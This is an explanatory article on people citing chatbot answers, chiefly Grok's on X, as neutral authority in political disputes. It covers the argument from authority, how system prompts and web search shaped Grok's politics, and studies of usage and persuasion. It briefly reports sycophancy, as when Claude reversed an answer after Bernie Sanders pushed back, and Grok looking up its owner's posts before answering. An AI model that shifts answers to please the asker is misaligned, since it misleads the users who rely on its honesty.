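# Chatbot answers cited as neutral authority in political argument

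## What it means to cite a chatbot as a neutral authority

People who argue about politics online have started to cite chatbots. They ask one to judge a claim, paste its answer under an opponent's post, or present it as an impartial source. These chatbots are assistants that companies offer to the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They run on large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The habit is easiest to observe with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it replies in public on the social network X when a user tags it.

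In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from X threads in which Grok took part between March and October 2025. In one example from Nigeria, a user asked Grok to suppose it was a voter there and to choose, "strictly" on competence, capacity and credibility, among Bola Tinubu, Peter Obi and Atiku Abubakar. Grok answered that Obi stood out on the available records and that his "cleaner record" gave him a "narrow edge". Another user then wrote that anyone who could not appreciate "this", apparently meaning the answer, was an enemy of the nation.

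Tinubu is the sitting president, and the election is on 16 January 2027 (Kwen, *Nigeria*, 2026). ThisDay's *Tinubu, Atiku, Obi, 15 Others Make INEC’s Final List of Presidential Candidates* (2026) reports that all three men are on the ballot. When it appeared, the newspaper was also running a headline in which the presidency called Obi overhyped and said he lacked the record to lead. So the campaigns are disputing what Grok presented as a reading of the record.

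### The argument from authority

The second user was making a very old kind of argument. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives its standard form: a source is an expert in some subject, the source asserts a claim within that subject, therefore the claim is true. Logic textbooks used to classify this as a fallacy. Walton, a philosopher who spent much of his career studying it, thinks that was too harsh, since everyone has to rely on doctors and engineers. He considers the argument reasonable but defeasible, meaning that it holds until someone gives a good reason to doubt it.

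His test is a set of questions for the listener. Is the source a credible expert in the field the claim belongs to? Is it reliable, which includes being honest and unbiased? Do other experts agree? Is the assertion based on evidence? What exactly did the source assert, and does that imply the claim? An appeal to authority is sound to the extent that these questions have satisfactory answers.

The Nigerian appeal to Grok is weak. It isn't clear what kind of expertise would qualify someone to name the "most competent candidate"; an auditor can assess a governor's accounts, but no profession certifies people to rank presidents. Readers can treat "available records" as evidence only if they can see which records are meant. One could ask other assistants the same question, but they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement would add less than agreement among independent experts. The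 plainest failure is in how the answer was quoted. Grok gave Obi a narrow edge, and the next post presented that as a test of loyalty to Nigeria.

Whether a chatbot has a stake in the argument is harder to judge. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) says one attraction of AI systems is that they work without the social and economic pressures that human experts face. That is true of Grok in one sense, since no candidate can offer it a government post. But Grok's owner has political opinions and has changed its answers to suit them, as the history of its instructions below shows.

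A successful challenge to a source removes a reason to believe its claim but doesn't show that the claim is false, so it proves less than people tend to think. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, so I conclude that it is red. If I then learn that a red light is shining on it, I lose my reason for thinking so, but the object may still be red. Similarly, an opponent who shows that Grok leans towards Obi has not shown that Obi is the worse candidate, and that question is as open as it was before anyone cited Grok.

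Lange thinks some AI systems can have expert authority, because what matters is whether a source is in a much better position than the listener and reliably gets things right, whatever goes on inside it. His cases are narrow ones, such as reading medical scans. Even there, he wants the user to weigh the output together with other reasons, and to hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the domain where people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably did not consider. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues, against this, that no AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. The dispute matters less for politics, because even Lange's more permissive view gives users reason to hold back from relying on a chatbot's ranking of Tinubu,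 Obi and Atiku. A later biopsy can show whether a scan reader was right, but no comparable check exists for the ranking, so it falls outside the domain where people have validated the system.

Calling the assistant a "witness" is also a loose use of the word. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack.

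People who cite a chatbot as a neutral authority also confuse an expert with a referee. *Two kinds of arguments from authority in the ad verecundiam fallacy* (2014) separates the authority of someone who knows from the authority of someone who holds an office, and explores the idea that the fallacy arises when people mix them up. A football referee's decision stands even when the replay shows it was wrong, because the league gave the referee the authority to decide. An expert's opinion does not stand once it is shown to be wrong. People who tag Grok to "settle this" want a ruling, though nobody in the thread has given the program the authority to make one. They defend the ruling by pointing to the breadth of its information.

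Citing a chatbot still works in an argument because its answers benefit from what Walton describes as a halo around expert pronouncements, which makes anyone who questions them look presumptuous. Chatbots add to this halo because people believe they are objective. *Appeal to aithority* (ploeh, 2025), a programmer's blog post, gave the chatbot version its punning name and described it as a growing trend.

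### Four things that "objective" can mean

In these disputes the word covers at least four separate claims.

An answer is *accurate* if it matches the facts. It is *objective*, as used from here on, if it does not depend on the personal leanings of whoever produced it, so someone else following the same procedure would get the same result. It is *neutral between parties* if it does not favour one political side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality in roughly this way in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. An answer is *free of human influence* if no person's choices shaped it.

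A thermometer reading can be objective without being accurate or free of human influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* imagines a day in Durham that feels hot to a local and cold to a Mexican visitor, though both accept that it was 21°C. That reading still depends on human influence, because people had to decide how the length of a column of fluid relates to temperature, and they could not check that decision without already having a thermometer they trusted. It could also be inaccurate, since a badly made thermometer gives everybody the same wrong number.

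An accurate answer is also not always a neutral one. Suppose a candidate claims to have halved a state's debt, but the accounts show that it rose. An accurate answer hurts the candidate, while an answer that finds some merit on both sides misleads the reader. Whether the accurate answer counts as neutral depends on the kind of neutrality meant. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. The correction about the debt can be neutral in procedure and aim, since the same check would apply to any candidate, but it cannot be neutral in effect.

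People who call a chatbot objective often seem to reason that no human wrote the answer, so no one's bias is in it, so it takes no side, so it is correct. None of these steps follows. The appeal of this reasoning is older than computers. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison gave the name "mechanical objectivity" to the scientific ideal of replacing personal discretion with fixed routine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it alongside Theodore Porter's argument that officials turn to numbers and procedures when they are too weak to have their own judgement accepted. Strangers quarrelling on X are in much the same position. They have no reason to trust each other, so a procedure looks attractive.

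But people could inspect the procedures in that tradition. When the Nixon administration tied US social security payments to the consumer price index, it took the yearly increase out of party bargaining, and anyone could look up the index and redo the calculation. Critics could also find and dispute the index's assumptions about what makes people better off. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues, using the example of calculators, that people can properly rely on a technology for a task when they understand well enough what it can and cannot do, but few of the people who quote Grok could explain how it arrived at Obi.

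### How an assistant produces an answer

To build a chatbot, developers first gather a very large collection of text and train a model to predict what comes next, until it can write fluently on almost any subject. The text contains the opinions of the people who wrote it, and the developers decide what to include. A candidate whose supporters write a great deal online may influence the model more than one whose supporters mostly talk in person.

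A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on human feedback. Raters compare possible answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Someone picks the raters and tells them what a good answer looks like. Fisher and colleagues say that bias enters through both the training text and this feedback, often by accident and sometimes deliberately.

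The next influence is the *system prompt*, the company's standing instructions, which the model receives with every user's question. Changing it is the easiest way to change an assistant's politics. Fortune (2025) quoted Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI as saying that a new system prompt can alter behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views that it could substantiate. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which the newspaper compared Grok's answers across the changes to its instructions. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the instructions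 had a strong effect but did not erase the leanings Grok acquired in training.

A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Someone quoting Grok that week could have got either answer, depending on the day.

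xAI does publish its system prompts, which ought to help. However, the AI researcher Simon Willison noticed that when the company explained a run of antisemitic posts by Grok that July, it blamed a line that did not appear in the published history. Outsiders can't be sure that the instructions they read are the ones in force.

Many assistants then search the web and use what they find in the answer. The company decides how the search works, and the people who write web pages determine what it can find. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reported Willison's discovery that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. An October 2026 study by Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, suggests that searching can greatly change the answer. It asked Grok and a GPT model from OpenAI whom to vote for in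 nearly 500 US midterm races. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Grok usually named someone, but declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers cut off its web access. The sample of 30 is small, but the change is too large to be due to chance.

The user's wording also affects the answer. Convovo told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), and OpenAI objected that the test ran through a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Nigerian user was less forceful but still chose which three candidates to compare and which three qualities to judge them by. A question about who would do most for the north, or for the price of food, might have produced another name.

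Finally, chance affects the answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers, and Fisher and colleagues note that a model could be neutral on average and still biased in a particular reply. Differences can also begin at the search step. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views* describes a case in which Grok looked up Musk's posts on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up its own earlier reported positions and answered "Palestine". A screenshot shows only one such answer, which a person chose to post, perhaps after seeing a few others.

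### Facts, mixed evidence and values

How much this matters depends on the question. How many parties have a candidate for president of Nigeria, for example, is a factual question with an answer on record. Dunamis and Abdulrasheed (2026) reported in *PROFILES* that the electoral commission cleared the candidates of 18 of the country's 22 registered parties. An assistant can get this wrong, but anyone can catch the mistake, whatever their politics.

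Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is also a question of fact, but a screenshot of a chatbot's answer is much less able to settle it. Economists have studied it for decades and still disagree, because results vary with the size of the increase, the local labour market and the places the researcher uses for comparison. A good answer includes that range of findings. An argument that cites a confident yes or no should fail Walton's question about other experts, because such an answer takes one side of a dispute among them.

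No amount of evidence would settle other questions, such as Fisher and colleagues' example of what share of a budget should go to schools. Evidence can show what extra teachers achieve, but people who agree on every figure can still disagree about how much that is worth compared with hospitals or lower taxes. Fisher and colleagues observe that even a reply that only gives the current share, say 30%, may read as an endorsement of it.

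The Nigerian question combines all of these. The posts each man has held are on record, but the evidence of how well he performed in them is mixed. Whether a cleaner record should outweigh longer experience is a value judgement, and Grok's "narrow edge" depends on that judgement. The word "strictly" makes the request sound like a request for a measurement, so it is easy to miss that somebody, or something, had to decide what matters in a president.

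People who study the practice disagree about its effects. Some argue that an assistant can give opponents a common set of facts because it has broad knowledge and belongs to neither camp. Others argue that people trust machines too readily. They may let an automated aid replace their own checking (*automation bias*) or assume that machines are more objective than humans (the *machine heuristic*). A third group argues that people hardly defer to chatbots at all and accept their answers only when those answers suit them.

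## How people bring chatbot answers into political arguments

People bring chatbots into political arguments for four main purposes. Some want to settle whether a claim is true. Others want support for a position they already hold. Some present the chatbot's answer as an admission that counts against somebody, and some use the chatbot to make an attack they would rather not make in their own name. A single post can serve several of these purposes, and the wording often doesn't reveal which. For example, "Is this true?" can be a sincere question or a way of calling someone a liar.

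### The referee

When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted on X about the Los Angeles protests of 2025, hundreds of people tagged Grok in the replies. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* looked at 434 of these replies and found that nearly 68% were requests for Grok to check the images or supply context. Others were for fun, such as requests for an account of the protests in pirate-speak.

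People make more of these requests during wars. In the first days of fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X filled with recycled footage and AI-generated videos of strikes that never happened. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from those days, in several languages, in which people asked Grok what was real. Musk encouraged this in March 2026, when, according to RTÉ, he told users to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post". RTÉ found that many of the answers people then got were wrong.

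Speed is a large part of the appeal of chatbot answers. Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that Grok typically took 59 seconds to answer requests such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. X's other checking system, Community Notes, shows user-written corrections only when raters who usually disagree both find them helpful. Of the 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about, 3.3% received a visible note, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok.

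People ask chatbots for rulings on very different kinds of question. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found users asking Grok for a verdict on a rumour that Donald Trump had died in office and on how far colonialism harmed Africans. Anyone could check the rumour, but the question about colonialism, like the one about the Nigerian candidates, depends partly on value judgements.

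### Ammunition

Some users already have a conclusion and want Grok to support it. Mei and colleagues describe a user who kept asking for lists of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of Covid, ten names at a time, and used the lists in an argument. Even if every name was accurate, the lists were weak evidence about vaccines, because the user never asked how many such campaigners had survived or how many vaccinated people had died.

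Another user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to people mentioned in the birthday book of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. The second question already contains the accusation, so any answer that takes it at face value will seem to confirm it. More often, people open with "isn't it the case that". Some don't ask anything and quote an earlier Grok post that supports their view.

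Grok doesn't always agree with the user who asks it. Chatbots tend to agree with the views or framing of the person asking, which researchers call *sycophancy*, but Mei and colleagues saw little of it in these public threads. Grok often stuck to its position and repeated its reasons. Users then sometimes argued with Grok instead of their original opponent, or dismissed it as biased. Some called it Musk's mouthpiece, while others thought it had been captured by left-wing ideology or the mainstream media.

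### The witness

On 19 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, published a nine-minute video in which he interviews Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sanders sits at one end of a long conference table, and at the other end a microphone stand holds a smartphone where the guest's face would normally be (Carvão, 2026).

Sanders asked how much of the information AI collects is being used, and what would surprise Americans about how companies collect it. Claude told him that the data came from all sorts of sources, including browsing history and purchases, Gizmodo reported. They then discussed how such data can influence what people buy and believe, and how they vote. Sanders used the interview to argue that AI companies had blocked serious regulation by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics. When he pushed back on one answer, Claude reversed its position, according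 to IBTimes UK.

In his caption, reproduced in Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026), Sanders called the AI's answers about the dangers of AI "shocking" and said they "should wake us up". Six days after the video, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The interview was therefore useful publicity for a campaign already under way.

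The video had over two million views within days. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* admired the idea of having the bot explain its own powers. On the right, RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026) mocked a senator for treating generated text as something close to "sworn testimony". The technology blog Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) objected to the suggestion that "even the AI itself admits" the danger, since a chatbot has no secrets and tends to agree with whoever is talking to it.

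I think Techdirt's objection is right, but the format is still persuasive because people give extra weight to an admission that hurts the speaker. If a tobacco executive says that cigarettes are addictive, we believe him partly because he had reasons to keep quiet, and partly because he has seen the company's files. Claude lost nothing by criticising the AI industry, and there is no sign that it drew on anything beyond the sort of criticism that journalists and campaigners have published for years. Its reversal makes the answer even weaker as evidence, just as a witness's second story is less credible than his first if he changed it because the questioner was unhappy.

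Claude may still have been right about data collection. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it was "actually pretty good on the issues". In the comments on *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (Schneier, 2026), a reader pointed out that the conversation identified Sanders as the speaker, and wondered how Claude would have answered an equally prominent politician from the other side. Gizmodo mentions a user who tried something similar, posing as Trump, and got a different answer. One user's experiment doesn't establish much, but it is the right experiment, and Sanders could have run it himself before filming.

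### The proxy

Someone who uses a chatbot as a proxy can avoid making a claim, whereas in the other uses the person usually makes one or at least presents the answer as evidence for one. Paisana, Couraceiro and Vasconcelos (2026), in *‘Grok, is this true?’*, found many examples in Portugal, where Grok began answering in threads about ten weeks before the parliamentary election of 18 May 2025. People replied to a politician's post by asking Grok which politician in the country lied the most and telling it to give only a name. Others asked how many lies a certain party leader told per day.

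If Grok names a liar, the user has not made the accusation personally. Paisana and colleagues call this "argumentation by proxy" and suspect that people do it to avoid responsibility for extreme statements. They inferred the motive from the wording of the posts and did not interview anyone, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to ask for a daily count of lies. Even if Grok doesn't answer, everyone who reads the question learns that the user thinks the party leader lies all the time.

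A more respectable use is to ask Grok to reprimand someone who has posted hate speech. Mei and colleagues report that Grok usually complies.

### How common each use is

Mei and colleagues found that people tagged Grok about 23,000 times an hour on average in the autumn of 2025, or more than half a million times a day. Grok answered roughly 62% of the time. Politics was the largest subject, accounting for 37% of conversations in their English sample. Migliarini and colleagues, whose collection of threads supplied the Nigerian example, sorted those conversations into 1,112 topics. The biggest included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, relations between Turks and Kurds, and vaccine safety.

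In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,555,275 fact-check requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, two assistants that answer on X, between February and September 2025. That figure is from the newest version of the paper, as Wack and Warren cite it. In an earlier version, which had a slightly higher total, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

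The daily number of fact-checking requests has probably grown since then. Wack and Warren's 10% sample of requests containing any of four stock phrases, such as "is this true", included 47,899 requests over two months. That implies about 8,000 a day from those phrases alone, more than the 2025 daily average for English fact-checking requests of all kinds. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, put the number of people asking for a fact-check at tens of thousands a day by March 2026.

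Three studies sorted posts by purpose, though their categories only loosely match the four uses. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) has the largest sample.

| Study | Sample | Period | Who sorted the posts | Seeking a check or information | Arguing or attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 41,735 interactions in English | 15 August to 17 November 2025 | A language model (Gemini) | 21.7% fact-checking | 18.9% supporting one's own argument, 13.5% debating with Grok |
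| Bobek and colleagues | 169,137 prompts in all languages | 7 March to 28 May 2025 | A language model (Gemma 3) | 17.8% verification | 12.5% debate |
| Paisana and colleagues | 525 replies to Portuguese parties and their leaders | 7 March to 18 May 2025 | Three researchers | 12.8% building knowledge | 47.2% innuendo, 15.8% moralising, 14.9% stereotyping |

General requests for information, which the table leaves out, were the largest category in the two large studies. They made up 51% of interactions in Mei and colleagues' study and 36.6% in Bobek and colleagues'. Many people who tag Grok in a political thread only want simple information, such as who is in a photograph.

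### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. Mei and colleagues, for example, labelled their interactions twice. The first time, an interaction could have several purposes, and 21.7% counted as fact-checking. The second time, they gave Grok a single role in each interaction. It was a "truth arbiter" in 11.2%, an "advocate", supporting the user's side, in 19.4%, an "adversary" in 12.2% and a "stooge" in 5%. Fact-checking was slightly more common than seeking support by the first count and much less common by the second.

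Bobek and colleagues gave each prompt one label and still found more verification than debate. But their debate category includes the question "who is right?", which plainly asks for a referee, as well as whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. I don't think we can tell from these studies whether more people want a referee or arguments for their own side, though the studies do show that both are common.

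The labels are also imperfect. Mei and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with their own on 100 conversations and found agreement of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Gemini sometimes labeled an argument with Grok as a request for facts. Bobek and colleagues had two assistants label 500 prompts by hand, who agreed at 0.67 on the same scale. If people who read the whole exchange disagree this often about what a user wanted, a difference of a few percentage points between studies means little.

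The samples differ too. Bobek and colleagues covered Grok's first twelve weeks in X threads, when many people were trying it out, and about half of the prompts in their sample were not in English. Mei and colleagues began collecting in August and included only English prompts. Both teams found prompts by starting from Grok's replies, so neither sample includes the many requests that got no answer.

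The Portuguese figures are so different mainly because the researchers sampled only replies to politicians and parties in the run-up to an election. People who reply to a party leader often want to attack the leader. A sample of all requests to Grok also includes people asking about films and football.

The 47.2% figure for innuendo also needs some care, because the three coders used that label for every post whose tone they could not determine. In one of their examples, a user asks which group owns a newspaper that a party leader writes for, and whether there are reports about its administrators' pay. That could be a smear or a reasonable question. A safer reading is that about 31% of the posts were openly moralising or stereotyping, about 13% were clearly looking for information, and nearly half were ambiguous.

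Of the 67 posts that sought information, 51 were replies to the right-wing populist party Chega or its leader, André Ventura. Among replies to everyone else, about 5% sought information. Perhaps Chega posted more claims that people could check, or perhaps its critics preferred checking to insults. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it shows that the mix of uses depends heavily on whose post people are replying to.

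People who ask a chatbot "is this true?" do not always want an answer. Wack and Warren used Claude to classify each query alongside the post it replied to, and it classified 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or not really questions. That figure is another model's estimate of what people meant, but if it is roughly right, a count of "is this true?" queries overstates the number of people who want to know.

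### Who asks

Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the Grok users in their sample made only one request. Debate accounted for 18.6% of prompts from users who came back, compared with 10.3% from one-time users, who asked for verification more often. This is consistent with many people trying Grok out of curiosity and a smaller group learning to use it in arguments.

The people who bring chatbot answers into political arguments are mostly ordinary but active users. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the typical account had 184 followers and nearly 5,000 posts. Among users who described themselves in their profiles as patriotic and conservative, Grok played the advocate in 30.5% of interactions, compared with 19.4% overall. This group was also among the most likely to argue with Grok.

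Renault and colleagues found that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users lean Democratic. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Each side seems to be choosing its own chatbot, which makes it harder to treat chatbots as a shared neutral authority. Reactions to Grok's fact-checks also divide along party lines.

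### How many people see the answers

Very few people see a typical answer. Mei and colleagues checked Grok's replies after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. Three quarters of the replies had no likes. Bobek and colleagues found a similarly low median of 44 views.

People typically call on Grok hours after a conversation has started, when most readers have moved on. About half of the calls in Mei and colleagues' sample came deep in a thread. The people who call on Grok have far fewer followers than the people who start the threads.

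The answers matter even though most get few views. A few replies become popular, which raises the average to 147 views, well above the median. Grok was posting about 200,000 replies a day in English, so together they were getting about 30 million views a day. And in an argument between two people, an audience of 20 still includes everyone the answer was meant for.

Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than posts by people replying in the same threads. They take this as a sign that users treat Grok as a tool rather than a member of the conversation. That may be right, but Grok could get fewer replies either because people ignore it or because its answer ends the argument, as a good referee's ruling would. Telling these apart would require tracking what the participants did and believed afterwards, which none of these studies did.

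Their threads are also unusually popular. Grok's posts in that collection averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample. The comparison between Grok and humans is still informative because it was made within threads, but the collection is a poor guide to how much attention an ordinary answer gets.

### Private chats and other platforms

All of these counts depend on Grok's public replies, which researchers can find by searching X. A person who asks ChatGPT a question in private and pastes a screenshot into a family group chat leaves no such public record. Bobek and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold even for the other assistants on X.

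Researchers have large collections of private chats, such as WildChat, which contains more than two million messages from about 200,000 users. Mei and colleagues note that in studies of private use, people mostly want help with writing, learning and finding information, and ask the assistant to take a side much less often. But chat logs don't record what users do with an answer after they close the window. If someone asks for "the main arguments against rent control", the log looks the same whether they are writing an essay or about to paste the answer under a neighbour's post.

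Paisana and colleagues cite a survey from Portugal in which about one person in ten used AI chatbots to verify information, and about twice that share did among those aged 18 to 24. Roughly a third relied on news brands they trusted. The survey asked how people check information, so these figures don't show how many go on to quote the chatbot to someone else.

The view count of a Grok reply on X also leaves out people who see only a screenshot of it, because those views count towards the post containing the screenshot. A screenshot can reach many more people than the original reply. Sanders's interview reached about a hundred thousand times as many viewers as the median Grok reply, but none of the methods used in these studies would have found it, because he never tagged a chatbot.

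## The case for using a chatbot as a shared referee

Some commentators think it is healthy for people to ask Grok to check claims. Social media lets users find a version of events that suits them, and a chatbot that gives everyone much the same answer might bring them back to a common set of facts. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls technologies with this effect "epistemically converging" and says they help "build a less polarized, more shared reality". The philosopher Dan Williams expects people to converge on what experts think. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his view that large language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after social media moved it away. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* is by a writer who had expected AI to worsen the loss of shared facts. xAI makes a similar promise by advertising Grok as "truth-seeking".

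Mewayz's *AI could reverse social medias worst consequence* recounts Matthews's example. Musk, who owns Grok, had claimed that Renée Good "tried to run people over" just before an immigration agent killed her in Minnesota in January 2026. Someone replied by asking Grok whether the video evidence was consistent with that claim. Grok's answer agreed with the mainstream press and other chatbots.

The first argument for a chatbot referee is speed. Human fact-checkers are few and often publish after a false claim has spread. Community Notes is also slow and appears on few posts, whereas an assistant answers in about a minute.

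A chatbot also draws on a wider record than any person can. Someone who knows why the flag on the moon stood out straight may know nothing about how hot the steel in the World Trade Center became, and an argument with a conspiracy theorist can easily involve both.

The last step in the argument is about pride. Someone who has spent an hour defending a claim in public has a reputation to protect, as does their opponent. An assistant has none, and a correction may be easier to accept from a machine than from someone who has just insulted you. On this view, the assistant can be fallible as long as it knows more than two strangers on X and has less stake in winning.

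### Whether people end up better informed

The argument would fail if chatbots misinformed the people who consulted them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this around the British general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 2,499 adults in the four days after the vote. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to look up politics or current affairs before the election, or about 13% of eligible voters. When asked more generally where they got political information, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% who named television.

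In the survey, 87% of the political users thought chatbots were accurate and 62% thought they were politically neutral. Those who saw a bias did not clearly agree on its direction. A shared referee needs this kind of reputation for accuracy and neutrality, but it may not have lasted, because the survey predates Grok's arrival in X threads and the publicity about Musk's changes to Grok's instructions.

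Luettgau and colleagues then ran a trial with 1,147 people, who rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid. Each person researched two topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and then rated all the statements again. Research made people agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones. The two methods worked about equally well, with an estimated difference of 0.02 compared with an overall effect of 0.26. The plausible range for the true difference, −0.09 to 0.13, extends beyond the ±0.05 that the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. So the trial rules out a large difference but doesn't show that the methods are equivalent.

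In another trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, report similar results from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without internet resources, but not substantively more than people using Google.

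These results are evidence against the fear that chatbots misinform voters, but they give little reason to prefer a chatbot to a search engine. Even the time saved was modest, with chatbot users spending about 18 minutes on their research and search users about 20. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* notes that a search engine returns a list of sources, while a chatbot returns a single fluent answer. That difference matters more for a referee, because two people who search can each find a page that supports them. A single answer can serve as a ruling, but an error in it does more damage for the same reason.

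Researching the four topics by either method also moved people towards progressive views, perhaps because the facts supported those views. Still, a conservative has some reason to be wary of a referee that moves people to the left, even if Google has the same effect.

### Election rumours

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested a chatbot on the kind of claim people fight about during campaigns. They used *prebunking*, which means refuting a rumour before people meet it. In the twelve days before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters took part. Most talked to a chatbot, and about one in nine read an article instead. The material refuted election rumours for some participants and covered another voting topic for the rest. Everyone then read two real articles making false claims, such as that thousands of non-citizens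 were on Nevada's voter rolls, and rated their agreement from 0 to 10.

Prebunking lowered agreement with the election rumours it covered by 0.32 points immediately and 0.20 points about a week later. It also reduced belief in rumours it did not cover. The immediate effect went in the same direction for Democrats, independents and Republicans, an encouraging sign that both sides might listen to a shared referee.

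But Republicans had started at about 7.0 and Democrats at about 2.5, so a shift of a third of a point left them almost as far apart as before. The election result affected trust in the system much more than prebunking did. Prebunking raised confidence in the national count by 0.16 points before the vote, but its effect was too small to distinguish from zero after Trump won. By then the difference between Republicans and other voters had moved by about a point.

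The article seems to have worked about as well as the chatbot, although too few people read it for a precise comparison. The researchers also gave the chatbot the relevant facts and a script, which is more help than Grok gets in a thread.

### Conspiracy theories

Conversations about conspiracy theories have produced the largest effects. In experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and discussed it with an AI model. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, a large drop for a short conversation, and was still lower two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence could not weaken such beliefs because they thought the beliefs met emotional or social needs.

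The participants expected a neutral AI, so perhaps they just deferred to it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this and several other explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and typically began at about 80.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
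|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective. The groups were too small to reveal a modest loss in the other versions, but Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that each kept at least half of the standard effect. The effect was slightly larger among people who trusted AI more, but people with fairly low trust still moved about 11 points more than similar people who had talked to the AI about something else.

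A second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who chatted about an unrelated subject. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% finished on the "false" side. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

These results support the view that evidence can still change minds, but they give less support to the idea of a referee, whose decision is supposed to stand whatever the reasons. Most of the persuasion came from the reasons the AI gave, and a large effect did not require it to appear neutral. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence.

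The weak version of the conversation is the closest to how people often use Grok. The AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it filled the conversation with stories and emotional appeals instead of evidence. Someone who posts "Grok says you're wrong" without the explanation gives the opponent even less. If the experiment is a guide, people who want to change an opponent's mind would do better to quote the evidence, and they don't need to mention Grok.

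Even a false claim can count as evidence in this sense, though, because it only has to sound relevant. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that, in a large set of experiments, political arguments packed with information were the most convincing, and the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

### Fewer personal attacks

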